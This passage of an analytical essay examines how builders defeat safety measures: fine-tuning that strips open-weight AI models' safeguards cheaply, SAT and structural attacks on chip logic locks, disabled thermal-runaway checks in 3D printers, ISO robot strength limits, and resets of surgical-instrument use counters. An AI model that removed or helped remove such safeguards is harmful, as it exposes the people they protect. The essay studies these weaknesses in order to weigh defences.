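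The results are less clear about whether filtering itself works. The faster form of the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on the training questions but was still 6 percentage points behind on new ones. There were only 100 new questions, so the gap is six answers and could be chance. More importantly, Rosati and colleagues did not run a faster form of the unfiltered model. They argue that the comparison that matters is between models in their fastest forms. If the unfiltered model can also be sped up, filtering may keep part of its advantage in that comparison.

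The reanalysis suggests that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one allows for this. That conclusion seems too strong for three runs each of four versions, all from one family of models and with one fixed amount of training. Elsewhere, the reanalysis limits the conclusion to these runs and says that filtering can still be useful. It dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or answer it.

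The proof doesn't depend on any of these runs. A designer who says a model can't do something because it never learned it still has to show that the model would be slow to learn it. Tse and colleagues hold that filtering can remain one of the better defences available, but that it isn't a guarantee.

### What removal costs

Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them harder. If they are right, the useful question is how much work removal takes.

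Removing a model's safeguards has often taken very little data or money. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Tse and colleagues report that some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing safeguards is harder with the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing and expertise. This gives robots less protection, because a robot model such as π0 is far smaller and a skilled developer can fine-tune it on a single machine.

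Also, only one person or team needs to do the work of removing a safeguard. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who don't alter weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of the original developer. Any of the last three can remove a safeguard and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of language models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist. A repairer could likewise download a retrained robot model and install it.

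These defences also lengthen training for designers. CTRAP made safety training 2.8 times slower, and the self-destruct term roughly tripled SEAM's training time. The extra training happens only once, so it is a small burden for a designer who sells thousands of robots.

A designer can avoid much of this by withholding the weights or delaying their release. Z.AI let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights, citing the risk that people could use the model for harmful as well as useful purposes. Tse and colleagues also describe early work on encrypting a model's weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on the largest models.

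## Chips that work only with a key the factory lacks

Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send the full layout of a chip to a company that does. That company can make extra chips and sell them, or use the layout to produce an altered version. In 2008, Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed a defence now called *logic locking*. The designer adds gates to the circuit so that it computes correctly only with a secret key, and loads the key after the chips come back from the factory. This history comes from *host 2015 paper and code online*, a post by one of the researchers who later attacked such locks.

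A robot's designer could use this kind of lock to make the motors depend on a safety controller. That would help only if the lock resisted attack, and researchers have been breaking such locks since at least 2012.

### A circuit with one key bit

Suppose the lifting robot's motor chip contains an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. One input is 1 when the program sends a move command, and the other is 1 when the floor is clear. To lock this circuit, the designer feeds the AND gate's output and the key bit into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ.

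| Program asks to move | Floor is clear | Correct output | Output with key 0 | Output with key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A key of 0 leaves the output unchanged, and a key of 1 reverses it. With the wrong key, the motor runs whenever it should be off, including when somebody is standing next to the arm. A wrong key in a music player only has to spoil the sound, but a robot's designer also has to make sure that a chip with the wrong key fails safely.

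If the designer used only XOR gates like this one, every key bit would be 0 and the factory could read the key off the layout. She can mix in XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs match and so need a key bit of 1, but the factory could then tell each bit from the type of gate. Designers therefore let layout software rearrange the gates. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software does this in predictable ways, so a machine-learning model can often infer the key from the result. This kind of attack needs no working chip, so a factory could begin before the product is on sale.

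Real locks can have 128 key bits or more, which is far too many for a builder to try every possible key.

### Ruling out keys with a working chip

A builder doesn't need to try every key if he has the locked design and one working chip. The factory already has the design, and anyone can buy a working chip once the product is in the shops. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, turned this into an automatic attack:

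1. A program looks for an input on which at least two of the remaining keys would give different outputs.
2. The builder gives this input to the working chip and records the output.
3. The program discards every key that would have given a different output.
4. The program repeats these steps until it can find no such input. The remaining keys then all make the chip behave identically, so any of them will do.

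In the toy circuit, one test is enough. The builder sets both inputs to 1, sees that the working chip outputs 1, and discards key 1. If every test ruled out half the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough for a 128-bit key. The program uses a SAT solver, software that searches for values satisfying a large set of logical conditions, so it doesn't have to list the keys.

The attack fully unlocked many circuits, even some whose locks made the chip 50% larger. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) concludes from this that the number of possible keys doesn't adequately measure a lock's security.

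In *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, Thornton (2026) counted exactly how many keys remained possible after each test. One example is an adding circuit with a 24-bit key, which has 16,777,216 possible values. The lock's gates interfere with one another, which is meant to stop a builder from working out the key one bit at a time. After one test with a random input, 131,072 keys remained. Further tests left 12,288, then 48, 6, 3, 3, 3 and finally 1.

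Thornton also measured seventy locked circuits from a published collection. Random tests ruled out at least 96 per cent of the possible keys for every circuit. Eleven tests were enough to identify one 32-bit key completely, and 23 were enough for one 64-bit key. A builder who chose inputs carefully would probably need fewer.

### Wrong keys that almost work

Designers responded by making each test less informative. In locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, each wrong key gives a wrong output on only one input pattern, and different keys fail on different patterns, so one test rules out only one key. When Thornton put a lock of this type on the adding circuit, 300 random tests ruled out 300 keys and left 16,776,916.

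The drawback is that a wrong key now causes very few errors. A circuit with ten inputs has 2^10, or 1,024, input patterns. If a wrong key causes an error on only one of them, a pirate can pick a key at random and sell a chip that works correctly on the other 1,023. Errors are rarer in circuits with more inputs. A circuit with 64 inputs that received 100 random patterns a second would make this error about once in six billion years.

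More generally, let ε be the share of input patterns on which a wrong key causes an error. The probability that this key survives t random tests is

(1 − ε)^t

If ε is 1/2, a wrong key has about one chance in a million of passing 20 tests. If ε is 1/1,024, it has a 98 per cent chance. The designer wants a large ε so that a wrongly keyed chip is useless, but a large ε also speeds up the search for the right key.

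The designer is unlikely to escape this by choosing a pattern that matters, such as one that occurs every time the robot starts, because a builder can easily test patterns that occur in ordinary use. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who add a small circuit that recognises the bad patterns and corrects the output.

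Thornton found an extreme case in eight circuits locked by another method. In each circuit, 41 random tests ruled out no keys, although he checked that the key does affect some outputs. A builder would struggle to identify the right key for such a chip but might not need it, since almost any key would probably work.

Some designers combined a lock that causes many errors with one that slows the search. *Double DIP* (Shen and Zhou, 2017) presented an attack that defeats combinations using SARLock by ruling out at least two wrong keys per test. *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* (Shen, Rezaei and Zhou, 2018) showed how to separate the key bits of the two locks and attack each group on its own. Other attackers stop searching once they have a key that produces the correct output often enough.

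### Attacks that go round the key

A factory with the layout can also look for the lock and cut it out. TTLock, from 2017, makes this harder by altering the original circuit so that it gives a wrong output for one secret input pattern. An added part corrects the error if the key is right, so cutting out that part leaves the error in place. But the altered circuit can contain traces of the secret pattern, which is also the key.

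In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) ran known attacks on four circuits, each with four kinds of 128-bit lock, and every attack succeeded.

| Lock | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| XOR and XNOR gates | 19 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Small tables that the key fills in | 23 seconds | 84 minutes |
| Anti-SAT | 23 seconds | 7 minutes |
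| TTLock | 2.5 minutes | 6.1 hours |

They used a single server with 32 processors, so even the slowest attack would cost a factory very little.

Aksoy and colleagues also attacked an older lock that contains AES, a standard cipher that nobody knows how to break. They got around the cipher by finding the wires where its output entered the rest of the circuit, removing the cipher, and treating those wires as the key bits of an ordinary lock. This took between 3.4 and 11.4 hours. The original key stayed secret, so extra chips from the same layout still wouldn't work. But the attack recovered the design, which is all a factory needs to make an altered chip without the lock.

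Their own lock combines a smaller cipher with TTLock and hides the connections between them. None of the attacks they tried broke it within three days. With the smallest cipher, the lock more than doubled the area of one small circuit but added only 1.6 per cent to the largest circuit.

Two other recent locks have already needed repairs. One is SCONE, from 2025, which adds extra inputs to a circuit so that searching the inputs takes longer. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, point out that each extra input is a combination of the original ones, so it adds nothing to the search. When the chip computed the extra inputs, they recovered the rule behind them in every test. On the ARM Cortex-M0, a processor common in small controllers, this took 110 seconds for 200 extra inputs and 226 seconds for 400. This removed one of the lock's defences, but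 they did not recover the key. They suggest a more complicated rule but acknowledge that they have no complete proof that it is secure.

STREAMLOCK uses a cipher to scramble the chip's outputs differently at every tick of its clock. With a wrong key, about half the output bits are wrong, and the usual search for the key fails because the same input doesn't always give the same scrambled output. Tambe and colleagues found that a factory could bypass the lock by connecting to the wires just before the scrambling, so they moved the scrambling to points inside the circuit. In the largest of three test circuits, this left more than 10^45 combinations of places to check. That number applies only to a blind search, and a builder who knew the places could still reconstruct the circuit. In wide circuits, the move also let a solver work out the key from the many cipher bits in use at once. After the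 researchers limited the lock to seven different bits per tick, the solver ran out of time.

Karn and colleagues propose encrypting a chip's list of gates, building a scrambled circuit from the result, and adding a second circuit to correct its outputs. They tested this only against attackers who have no working chip. According to their equations, a wrong key bit just reverses one output, so a builder with a working chip could apparently find a usable key by comparing its outputs once with those of the locked chip.

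This record gives good reason to distrust a new lock that has survived only its designers' tests, but it doesn't prove that every future lock will fail. Aksoy and colleagues expect attackers to break any lock that doesn't rely on provably secure cryptography, but their experiments cover only a few locks and circuits, and the AES lock shows that a strong cipher isn't enough. The record is also selective, because researchers prefer to publish successful attacks, and nobody may have tried very hard to break an obscure lock that remains unbroken.

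Most of the tests use standard circuits and assume that the attacker already has an accurate diagram of the gates. A factory can get this from the layout, but a repairer would have to take a chip apart layer by layer, which needs expensive equipment. So the times in the table are weak evidence of what a repairer could do. But once someone finds a key that works in every chip of a model, they can pass it on to repairers at no cost.

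### Tying the key to a safety controller

The lifting robot could have one chip that drives the motors and another, the safety controller, that reads the scanner and triggers a stop. The designer could lock the motor chip so that only a genuine safety controller can unlock it. The robot couldn't lift crates without the controller, which would make the controller structurally essential. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a robot.

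In the closest experiment, described in *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs*, Ye and Ikeda (2026) locked the processor circuit that lets the operating system take full control of the machine. Each time it starts, the processor sends its chip number and a new random number to a key provider, which returns the key in encrypted form. A builder can't reuse a recorded reply, because the random number changes each time.

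The lock added 6 to 7 per cent to the circuitry and cut the score on a test of operating-system calls by a third, but it hardly affected ordinary calculations. Ye and Ikeda estimate its security at 41 bits, which means that breaking it would take about two trillion steps, a number an ordinary computer could carry out. They argue that a real attack would be much harder, because the estimate assumes that the attacker can collect unlimited data about a single secret, whereas their system generates a new secret each time it starts.

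In the lifting robot, the safety controller could provide the key. It would be inside the robot, unlike the server that Vanderelst and Winfield suggested for checking a robot's ethical rules, so a network failure wouldn't stop the arm. Both chips would need memory that the builder can't read. If every robot used the same secret, one leak would unlock them all, so each pair of chips should have its own secret. Aksoy and colleagues mention earlier work that ties unlocking to physical differences between individual chips.

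The designer would also have to stay in the supply chain. Someone has to load the secrets after manufacture and keep them from the factory that assembles the robots. When a safety controller fails ten years later, someone has to pair a new one with the old motor chip. If the designer has gone out of business by then, the robot arm won't start even though its other parts work, and the owner has a good reason to look for a way around the lock. Some owners would resent the arrangement anyway, as hospitals may resent surgical instruments with chips that count their uses.

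Such a lock is also difficult to make both safe and hard to remove. The safest response to a missing key is to keep the brakes closed, but if a single signal releases the brakes, a builder can supply that signal himself. Spreading the lock through the calculations that set the motor currents would make it harder to remove, but a wrong key might then make the arm swing unpredictably. The designer would probably need a separate circuit to hold the brakes when the key is wrong, and the builder could attack that circuit too.

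Even a perfect lock would show only that the genuine controller is present, and the builder could still feed that controller false scanner readings.

The builder could also use a different motor chip. Many companies sell controllers for ordinary electric motors, and a competent engineer could connect one to the lifting robot and write new software for it. This might take weeks for a simple arm and much longer for a humanoid with dozens of joints. The builder would then no longer need the key, and an independent maker would never have needed it. The lock therefore protects best when other chips can't do the same job, or when replacing the chip costs more than the builder would save.

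In September 2026, Sinha and colleagues called it "an important open question" whether designers can shift safety from software into a robot's hardware. They suggest self-authenticating sensors. With these, the controller could keep the motors locked unless a genuine scanner had signed the readings. The builder might still put a screen showing an empty floor in front of the scanner, or mount the scanner facing a wall. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a robot can't avoid a hazard that its sensors don't detect, however good its software is.

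## Safety that comes from the physics of a part

A motor that is too weak to break a bone stays too weak even if somebody rewrites the robot's software. Designers can therefore choose parts whose physical properties keep them within safe limits. Builders can leave out a safety check that exists only in software, as several makers of desktop 3D printers did. At least one company has since fitted a heater that limits its own temperature.

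### Printers that kept heating

A desktop 3D printer is in effect a small robot that melts a plastic thread and lays it down in layers. Its nozzle sits in a metal block that also holds an electric heater and a temperature sensor. A controller keeps the block at a target temperature, say 200 °C, by switching the heater on whenever the sensor's reading is too low.

If the sensor falls out of the block, it measures the air. The controller then receives a reading of perhaps 25 °C and, because the reading never reaches 200, keeps the heater on at full power. Engineers call this *thermal runaway*. It can also happen when the heater falls out and the sensor stays in. A reader commenting on *3D Printer Tragedy Claims a Life* (2016), on the electronics site Hackaday, described a 2012 printer whose sensor had fallen out. Plastic touching the nozzle caught fire while the computer showed 22 °C.

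A few lines of firmware, the program stored in the controller, can prevent this. Many makers base theirs on Marlin, which is free. An early version of its check stopped the printer if the temperature reading stayed more than 4 °C below the target for 40 seconds. Such checks add nothing to the cost of the parts, but they can cause false alarms. According to Duet3D's *Heater faults*, electrical noise in a sensor can trigger a similar check in another firmware.

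Some makers may have left the check out without meaning to. On the forum of OctoPrint, free software for running 3D printers, a user compared the firmware of the Wanhao Duplicator i3 Plus with Marlin's history. The user concluded that Wanhao had started from a copy dating from about February 2014, and that Marlin gained the check that June or July. If so, Wanhao could have left the check out just by continuing to use an old copy, without ever deciding against it.

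Anycubic's i3 Mega differs because its firmware came from a version of Marlin that already had the check. In the settings file that Anycubic published for early units, the two lines that turn on the protection for the nozzle and the heated bed each begin with two slashes, so the compiler ignores those lines. An owner could restore the protection by deleting the four slashes and reinstalling the firmware. Anycubic's support staff later told a customer that every version warns of a loose sensor, so the file may not match every unit.

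Since version 1.3.7, OctoPrint has displayed a warning when it detects firmware known to lack the check. But it can't query most printers to find out whether the check is on, so it relies on a list of suspect names. Anycubic's published firmware would have sent the same identification as a safe copy of Marlin. OctoPrint's developer found a way to recognise Anycubic's firmware only after a user noticed an Anycubic programmer's name in the text the printer sends at start-up.

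### The fires

The Anet A8 had the worst reputation of the cheap printers. In *3D Printer Safety* (2018), Kerry Stevenson, who runs the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, considered the missing check the most damning problem with early A8 units. One version of the printer's firmware is dated May 2016.

The clearest case is from March 2018. According to Hackaday's *3D Printer Halts And Catches Fire*, the heater of an A8 printer came out of its block and touched a plastic part that the owner had added near the fan. He had just replaced the controller board, and the standard firmware kept the heater on even though the sensor's reading was not rising, when most firmware would have shut the printer down.

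Another A8 caught fire in December 2018, ten hours into a print. Its owner knew about the A8's reputation and had added a fuse, thicker wires and a separate switch for the heated bed. Nobody established the cause, so this fire is poor evidence about the missing check.

Writers have also linked the A8 to a death, apparently by mistake. Stevenson recalls in Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway* (2025) that an A8 caught fire, ignited hairspray and then a magician's flash paper, and killed someone. The details match a fire that killed a 17-year-old boy in Lincoln, England, in December 2015. But The Lincolnite's *Inquest hears Lincoln teen died in fire after using hairspray* (2016) gives no make of printer and doesn't mention thermal runaway. The coroner found that propane from the hairspray had built up in a small office and that either a spark or the printer's hot plate had ignited it,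 which a working runaway check would not have prevented.

Stevenson also says that Anet later turned the check on and that all desktop printers of this kind now have it. He doesn't cite a survey, but makers clearly now treat it as standard. Printers still start fires, including one in a converted garage in Kempston, England, in April 2025. Bedfordshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Domestic building fire* (2025) records that fire as accidental but doesn't give the printer's make or the fault. Berkeley Lab's *Fire prevention and thermal control* lists thermal runaway among the main ignition hazards and describes such incidents as statistically rare.

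### A heater that limits itself

If the transistor that switches the heater breaks in the "on" position, the firmware can't turn the heater off, however good its checks are. One contributor to OctoPrint's forum therefore recommended choosing a heater that can't ignite the plastic even at full power.

To see what this requires, suppose a heater has resistance R and runs on voltage V. It produces V²/R watts of heat. The block loses heat faster as it gets hotter, roughly in proportion to the difference between its temperature T and the room's. The temperature stops rising when the two are equal:

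V²/R(T) = h(T − T_room)

Here h is the heat lost per degree of difference, and R(T) is the resistance at temperature T. A hypothetical heater with a fixed resistance of 14.4 ohms on a 24-volt supply produces 576/14.4, or 40 watts. If it loses 0.08 watts per degree, the block has to be 500 degrees hotter than the room to lose that much. In a 25 °C room it settles at 525 °C, which is hot enough to set many plastics alight.

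The resistance of some ceramic heaters rises as they warm up. Suppose it starts at 14.4 ohms and rises steadily, doubling by 275 °C.

| Temperature | Resistance | Heat produced | Heat lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 14.4 ohms | 40 W | 0 W |
| 150 °C | 21.6 ohms | 26.7 W | 10 W |
| 275 °C | 28.8 ohms | 20 W | 20 W |
| 400 °C | 36 ohms | 16 W | 30 W |

Below 275 °C, the heater produces more heat than the block loses, and above 275 °C it produces less. The temperature therefore settles at 275 °C without a sensor or a program.

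A heater with a fixed resistance of 28.8 ohms would also settle at 275 °C. But it would give only 20 watts from the start, so the printer would take much longer to warm up. The self-limiting heater starts at 40 watts, so a builder has less reason to object to it.

Bambu Lab's *Thermal Runaway?* describes a real heater of this type. The company, a large maker of desktop printers, says that if both the sensor and the software protection failed, the nozzle's temperature would level off at around 400 °C, depending on the surroundings. The plastic inside would break down and smoke but, according to the company, would not catch fire. Bambu Lab published this account of its own product in response to a video blogger whose tests had raised doubts about the printers' software protection.

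The heater is close to structurally essential, because the printer can't melt plastic without one. Researchers had to train language models to lose their abilities along with their safeguards, but here one piece of ceramic provides both the heat and the safeguard. A builder could still leave out the safeguard, though, because a cheap heater with a fixed resistance would melt plastic just as well.

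A builder may not have to replace the heater to raise its temperature limit. If he connects the invented self-limiting heater to a 36-volt supply, the same equation gives about 445 °C instead of 275 °C. Wrapping the block so that it loses heat half as fast gives about 415 °C. The limit depends on the heater, the supply and the cooling, and a builder can change any of them without knowing that it affects safety.

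### Relaxing the software because the part is safe

Bambu Lab's printers have a software check as well. It cuts the power within five seconds if someone unplugs the sensor, but waits three minutes to do so if the sensor is connected and lying outside the block. A shorter wait would cause false alarms, for example when an owner pokes the nozzle with a metal tool and cools it. The company considered the long wait acceptable because the heater was safe anyway, but promised to shorten it.

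This is reasonable for the original printer but risky for a replacement build. Suppose a repairer fits the fixed heater from the example above, and it takes 12 joules to warm the block by one degree. If the sensor falls out at 200 °C, the temperature after t seconds is

T = 525 − 325 e^(−t/150)

A check that acts after 40 seconds would stop the heating at about 276 °C. One that acts after three minutes would let the block reach about 427 °C. By changing only the heater, the repairer has made the software check much less useful.

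A safe nozzle also doesn't make the rest of the machine safe. *Bambu Lab Recalls A1 3D Printers* (June 2024), a notice from the American consumer safety regulator, CPSC, announced the recall of about 12,800 printers because the cable to the heated bed could short-circuit if it bent. Bambu Lab had received 19 reports of damaged cables, one of which had sparked, and no reports of injuries.

The A1 later had trouble with a part that protects by its own physics, a component on the power board whose resistance is high when cold. This limits the surge of current when the printer starts to warm up. Owners found charred or melted cases around the component. According to Tom's Hardware's *New video of melted Bambu Lab A1 sparks debate*, Bambu Lab replied in January 2026 that nobody had reported a fire and that it had changed the hardware in the third quarter of 2025. A later video showed a much more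 badly melted A1, but the cause of the damage is disputed.

### Arms too light and weak to do much harm

The same idea applies to collisions. Engineers call a change to the machine itself that removes or reduces a hazard *inherently safe design*. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, puts it ahead of guards, protective devices and written warnings. The reason, according to its 2010 edition, is that features inherent in a machine are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, and people may bypass them (as they often do at work) or not follow instructions. This reasoning assumes that the machine stays the same, but a builder can change it.

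An arm of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². Suppose one arm has a mass of 10 kilograms and moves at 0.25 metres per second, while the crate-lifting robot's arm has a mass of 40 kilograms and moves at 1 metre per second.

- light arm: ½ × 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.3 joules
- lifting robot's arm: ½ × 40 × 1² = 20 joules

The first is like a 1-kilogram bag of sugar falling 3 centimetres, and the second like the same bag falling 2 metres. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the parts of an arm near its base move more slowly than the tip. The energy doubles if the mass doubles and quadruples if the speed doubles.

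How much a blow hurts depends on the softness of the collision as well as its energy, because a softer collision spreads the force over a longer time. If the arm hits a person through padding of stiffness k, and the person can't move away, the greatest force is about v√(mk). For the light arm and padding of 10,000 newtons per metre, this is 79 newtons. Padding a quarter as stiff halves the force to 40 newtons. A compliant joint, which has a spring between the motor and the arm, helps similarly, because the person doesn't have to stop the motor and gears at the same instant as the arm.

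An arm can also hurt someone while moving slowly, by pressing a hand against a table. The motor's strength then matters more than the arm's speed. If a joint can exert a turning force of 25 newton-metres, the arm can push with 50 newtons at half a metre from the joint and 100 newtons at a quarter of a metre. A motor that seems weak at the gripper may therefore crush fingers close to the joint.

### The limits in the 2025 robot standard

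The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the standard for bare industrial robots, recognises weak ones as a separate class. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the three conditions for Class I:

- The moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less.
- The tip can't move faster than 250 millimetres per second.
- The arm can't exert more than 50 newtons, as measured by a test in the standard.

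The robot has to meet these limits at its maximum capability, without help from its safety functions. A powerful arm that software holds to 250 millimetres per second is therefore in Class II, with nearly all other industrial robots. This is the right rule if builders may alter the software. Inspectors have to test carefully, because a strong arm with a software limit would behave like a weak one until somebody removed the limit.

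The 50-newton figure comes from experiments at the University of Mainz on when people begin to feel pain. Ferraro and colleagues report that this force is below the pain threshold for every body part tested. A 50-newton force on the standard's smallest contact area, 0.5 square centimetres, produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the threshold.

These figures exclude the tool at the end of the arm because the standard covers the robot without it. If a builder attaches a blade with a contact area of 1 square millimetre, the same 50 newtons produce 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. The second part of ISO 10218 covers the complete installation, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on standards committees for robot safety. That part limits pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force,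 which matters most when a large surface hits someone. It also distinguishes between trapping a person's hand and merely pushing their arm aside.

Umbreit calls the Class I machines "very weak robots" and says that some recent light robots come very close to inherently safe design. The standard therefore requires less of Class I control systems. It rates safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. Class I robots need only level b, which allows up to about one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and can be met with a single unmonitored circuit. Class II robots usually need level d, which allows fewer than one in a million hours.

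This creates the same problem as Bambu Lab's three-minute wait. If a workshop puts stronger motors into a Class I robot, the robot becomes strong but still has a control system meant for a weak one, so it may be more dangerous than a Class II robot of the same strength.

Since 7 September 2026, European law has presumed that machines built to the new edition meet the legal safety requirements it covers. However, the standard excludes consumer products, healthcare robots, military robots and service robots in places open to the public. So a household robot doesn't have to meet the standard's Class I limits, even if it operates close to children.

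### When a builder has reason to switch

Many of the methods that defeat software safeguards don't work on weak parts. A builder can reverse a line of code, retrain the model or feed the controller false scanner readings, and the light arm still can't hit anyone with more than about 0.3 joules. But it can push a pan of boiling water off a stove or give a patient the wrong pills, and the aggressive robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment did its harm by pointing.

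The main threat to such a limit is that the safe part can do less. An arm that can exert at most 50 newtons can't hold up more than about 5 kilograms, even if the arm itself weighs nothing, so the lifting robot couldn't lift 12-kilogram crates.

Speed also affects how much work an arm can do. Suppose the crates are light enough for a Class I arm, each has to travel 1.5 metres, and gripping and releasing it takes 5 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm takes another 12 seconds to go there and back, so it moves about 210 crates an hour. At 1 metre per second, the round trip takes 3 seconds and the arm moves 450 crates an hour. A warehouse owner who would otherwise have to buy a second robot has a strong reason to pay for faster motors.

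Springy joints and padding also have drawbacks. A flexible arm sags under a load and takes time to stop shaking, so a builder who wants accurate work may stiffen it. A printer whose heater settles at 275 °C can't print plastics that need a hotter nozzle. Bambu Lab's limit of about 400 °C lets customers print more plastics and gives them less reason to replace the heater, but it also lets the heater get hotter when something fails.

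Most builders probably won't replace a weak part that does the job as well as a stronger one. An arm that hands small screws to a worker gains little from a bigger motor, which would also cost more and use more electricity. But price can also work against safety, because a cloner may pick the cheapest 24-volt heater that fits the hole without asking why the original was ceramic.

A designer can make it harder to switch to a stronger part by keeping everything around the part weak too. Lifting a 12-kilogram crate at 1 metre per second takes about 118 watts, so a robot with a 30-watt power supply can't lift it that fast with any motor. The builder would need a new supply, and probably thicker wires, stronger gears and a stiffer frame, which means rebuilding much of the robot. But parts with so little strength to spare may wear out sooner, and every repair gives the builder a chance to fit something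 stronger.

The standard is meant to deal with such changes through the instructions. Ferraro and colleagues point out that the manufacturer must tell the firm that installs the robot which tests are needed after someone changes a part that can affect safety. Those instructions could help an honest workshop if they reach it, but a cloner who measured a finished robot would never have received them.

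## Use limits and guards on machines in service

Lawsuits and factory surveys show that businesses make the effort to defeat the limits designers build into machines. One of the most detailed records concerns the da Vinci, a surgical robot whose instruments stop working after a set number of uses. Since 2019, repair firms and hospitals have sued its maker, Intuitive Surgical, and the cases have made public much information that manufacturers normally keep private.

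### A counter in every instrument

A surgeon operates the da Vinci from a console, and the robot's arms copy her hand movements with small instruments inside the patient. These instruments, called EndoWrists, include scissors, forceps and scalpels, and each has a wrist-like joint worked by fine cables and pulleys. *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Koh, 2026), an appeal court's opinion, describes a counter in each instrument, which Intuitive typically sets to ten. The counter goes down by one each time somebody activates the instrument, however briefly or gently the surgeon then uses it. When it reaches zero, the instrument stops working and the hospital has to buy another.

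An instrument cost about 2,700 dollars in 2019, according to Surgical Instrument Service Company's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2025). That is about 270 dollars for each of ten uses.

Rebotix, a repair firm, developed a chip that, when placed inside a used instrument, makes the robot accept a new count of uses. Surgical Instrument Service Company (SIS) began selling these resets to hospitals in 2019 for 40 per cent less than the price of a new instrument, or about 1,620 dollars for ten more uses. A hospital that bought a new instrument and had it reset once would pay 4,320 dollars for 20 uses, or 216 dollars a use, a fifth less than without the reset.

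Rebotix says it spent millions of dollars on the method. If it spent $3 million and kept the full price of each reset (both assumptions are invented), it would have recovered the money after about 1,850 resets, which is not many in a country with more than 5,000 da Vinci robots.

### How long the counter held

Outside companies learned to reset the counter on the older instruments first. Judge Martínez-Olguín (2024), in *Order Re: Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, dates the older Si robot to 2009 and the newer Xi to 2014. Rebotix first asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, to clear its procedure in December 2014, so it presumably had some method for the older instruments within six years of the Si's launch. By early 2019, Rebotix and another firm, Restore Robotics, had sold significant numbers of reset instruments.

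The use limits on Xi instruments took longer to get around. SIS accuses Intuitive of redesigning its instruments to prevent resets, and in December 2020 Rebotix was suing because it could not use the workaround on them, according to MLex's *Intuitive Surgical moves to dismiss antitrust claims over repairs of surgical equipment* (2020). Restore Robotics (2025) announced that on 11 March 2025 the FDA had cleared it to remanufacture one kind of Xi scissors. Surgeons soon used remanufactured instruments on patients, according to Medical Design & Development's *Restore's Remanufactured Surgical Robot Instruments Used on Humans for First Time* (2025). The FDA (2026) cleared two more Xi instruments, a hook and a spatula for cauterising tissue, on 26 March 2026.

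| | Si | Xi |
|---|---|---|
| Robot introduced | 2009 | 2014 |
| Repairers' progress | Significant sales by early 2019 | Rebotix still unable to reset in December 2020 |
| First FDA clearance | 30 September 2022 | 11 March 2025 |

Rebotix was therefore unable to get past the newer counter for about six years, and somebody had a working method by March 2025 at the latest. FDA clearance dates don't reliably show when a counter was first defeated, because hospitals were using reset Si instruments at least three years before the FDA cleared any. Restore had also settled a lawsuit with Intuitive by 2025, so its clearance doesn't prove that it got past the newer counter without help.

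### Safety limit or sales plan

People disagree about whether the counter is a safety mechanism. The maker, Intuitive Surgical, presents its case in its *Brief of Appellee* (2025). Its engineers struggled at first to make an instrument a few millimetres wide that would survive even one or two operations, and eventually made instruments that lasted ten, with sterilisation in between. Intuitive sent the FDA its test data and a proposed limit, and the FDA cleared the instruments with that limit. When Intuitive later wanted to raise the limit based on its own tests, the FDA made it submit the data and apply again.

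Intuitive also argues that the resets were dangerous because opening the instrument and changing the circuit board could leave debris that falls into the patient, or give somebody an electric shock. The FDA found 51 deficiencies in Rebotix's application, which Rebotix then withdrew. In 2017, Intuitive learned that an instrument modified by Rebotix had malfunctioned during surgery. It says it asked Rebotix three times for evidence that the modified instruments were safe and never got a reply.

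The repairers see the use limit as a commercial restriction. Surgical Instrument Service Company (SIS) relies on the business plan from Intuitive's founding in 1995, in which Intuitive predicted that most of its revenue would come from "high margin" instruments rather than robots. Intuitive would limit how many times hospitals could reuse the instruments, and would set that limit considering its costs and desired profit. Later, the marketing department set the target number of uses, and Intuitive tested the instruments only up to that target. Rebotix tested a representative sample through 29 uses and a smaller sample through more than 50, and reported no material wear. SIS serviced instruments for about six hospitals over about six months, with no evidence of harm to patients.

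Both accounts can be largely true. Cables wear out, so an instrument needs some limit, and a count is easy to enforce. But a counter that records a short, gentle use the same way as a long, hard one measures wear badly. If marketing at Intuitive chose the target of ten uses before the engineers tested it, the tests showed only that ten uses were safe, and the instruments might have lasted much longer.

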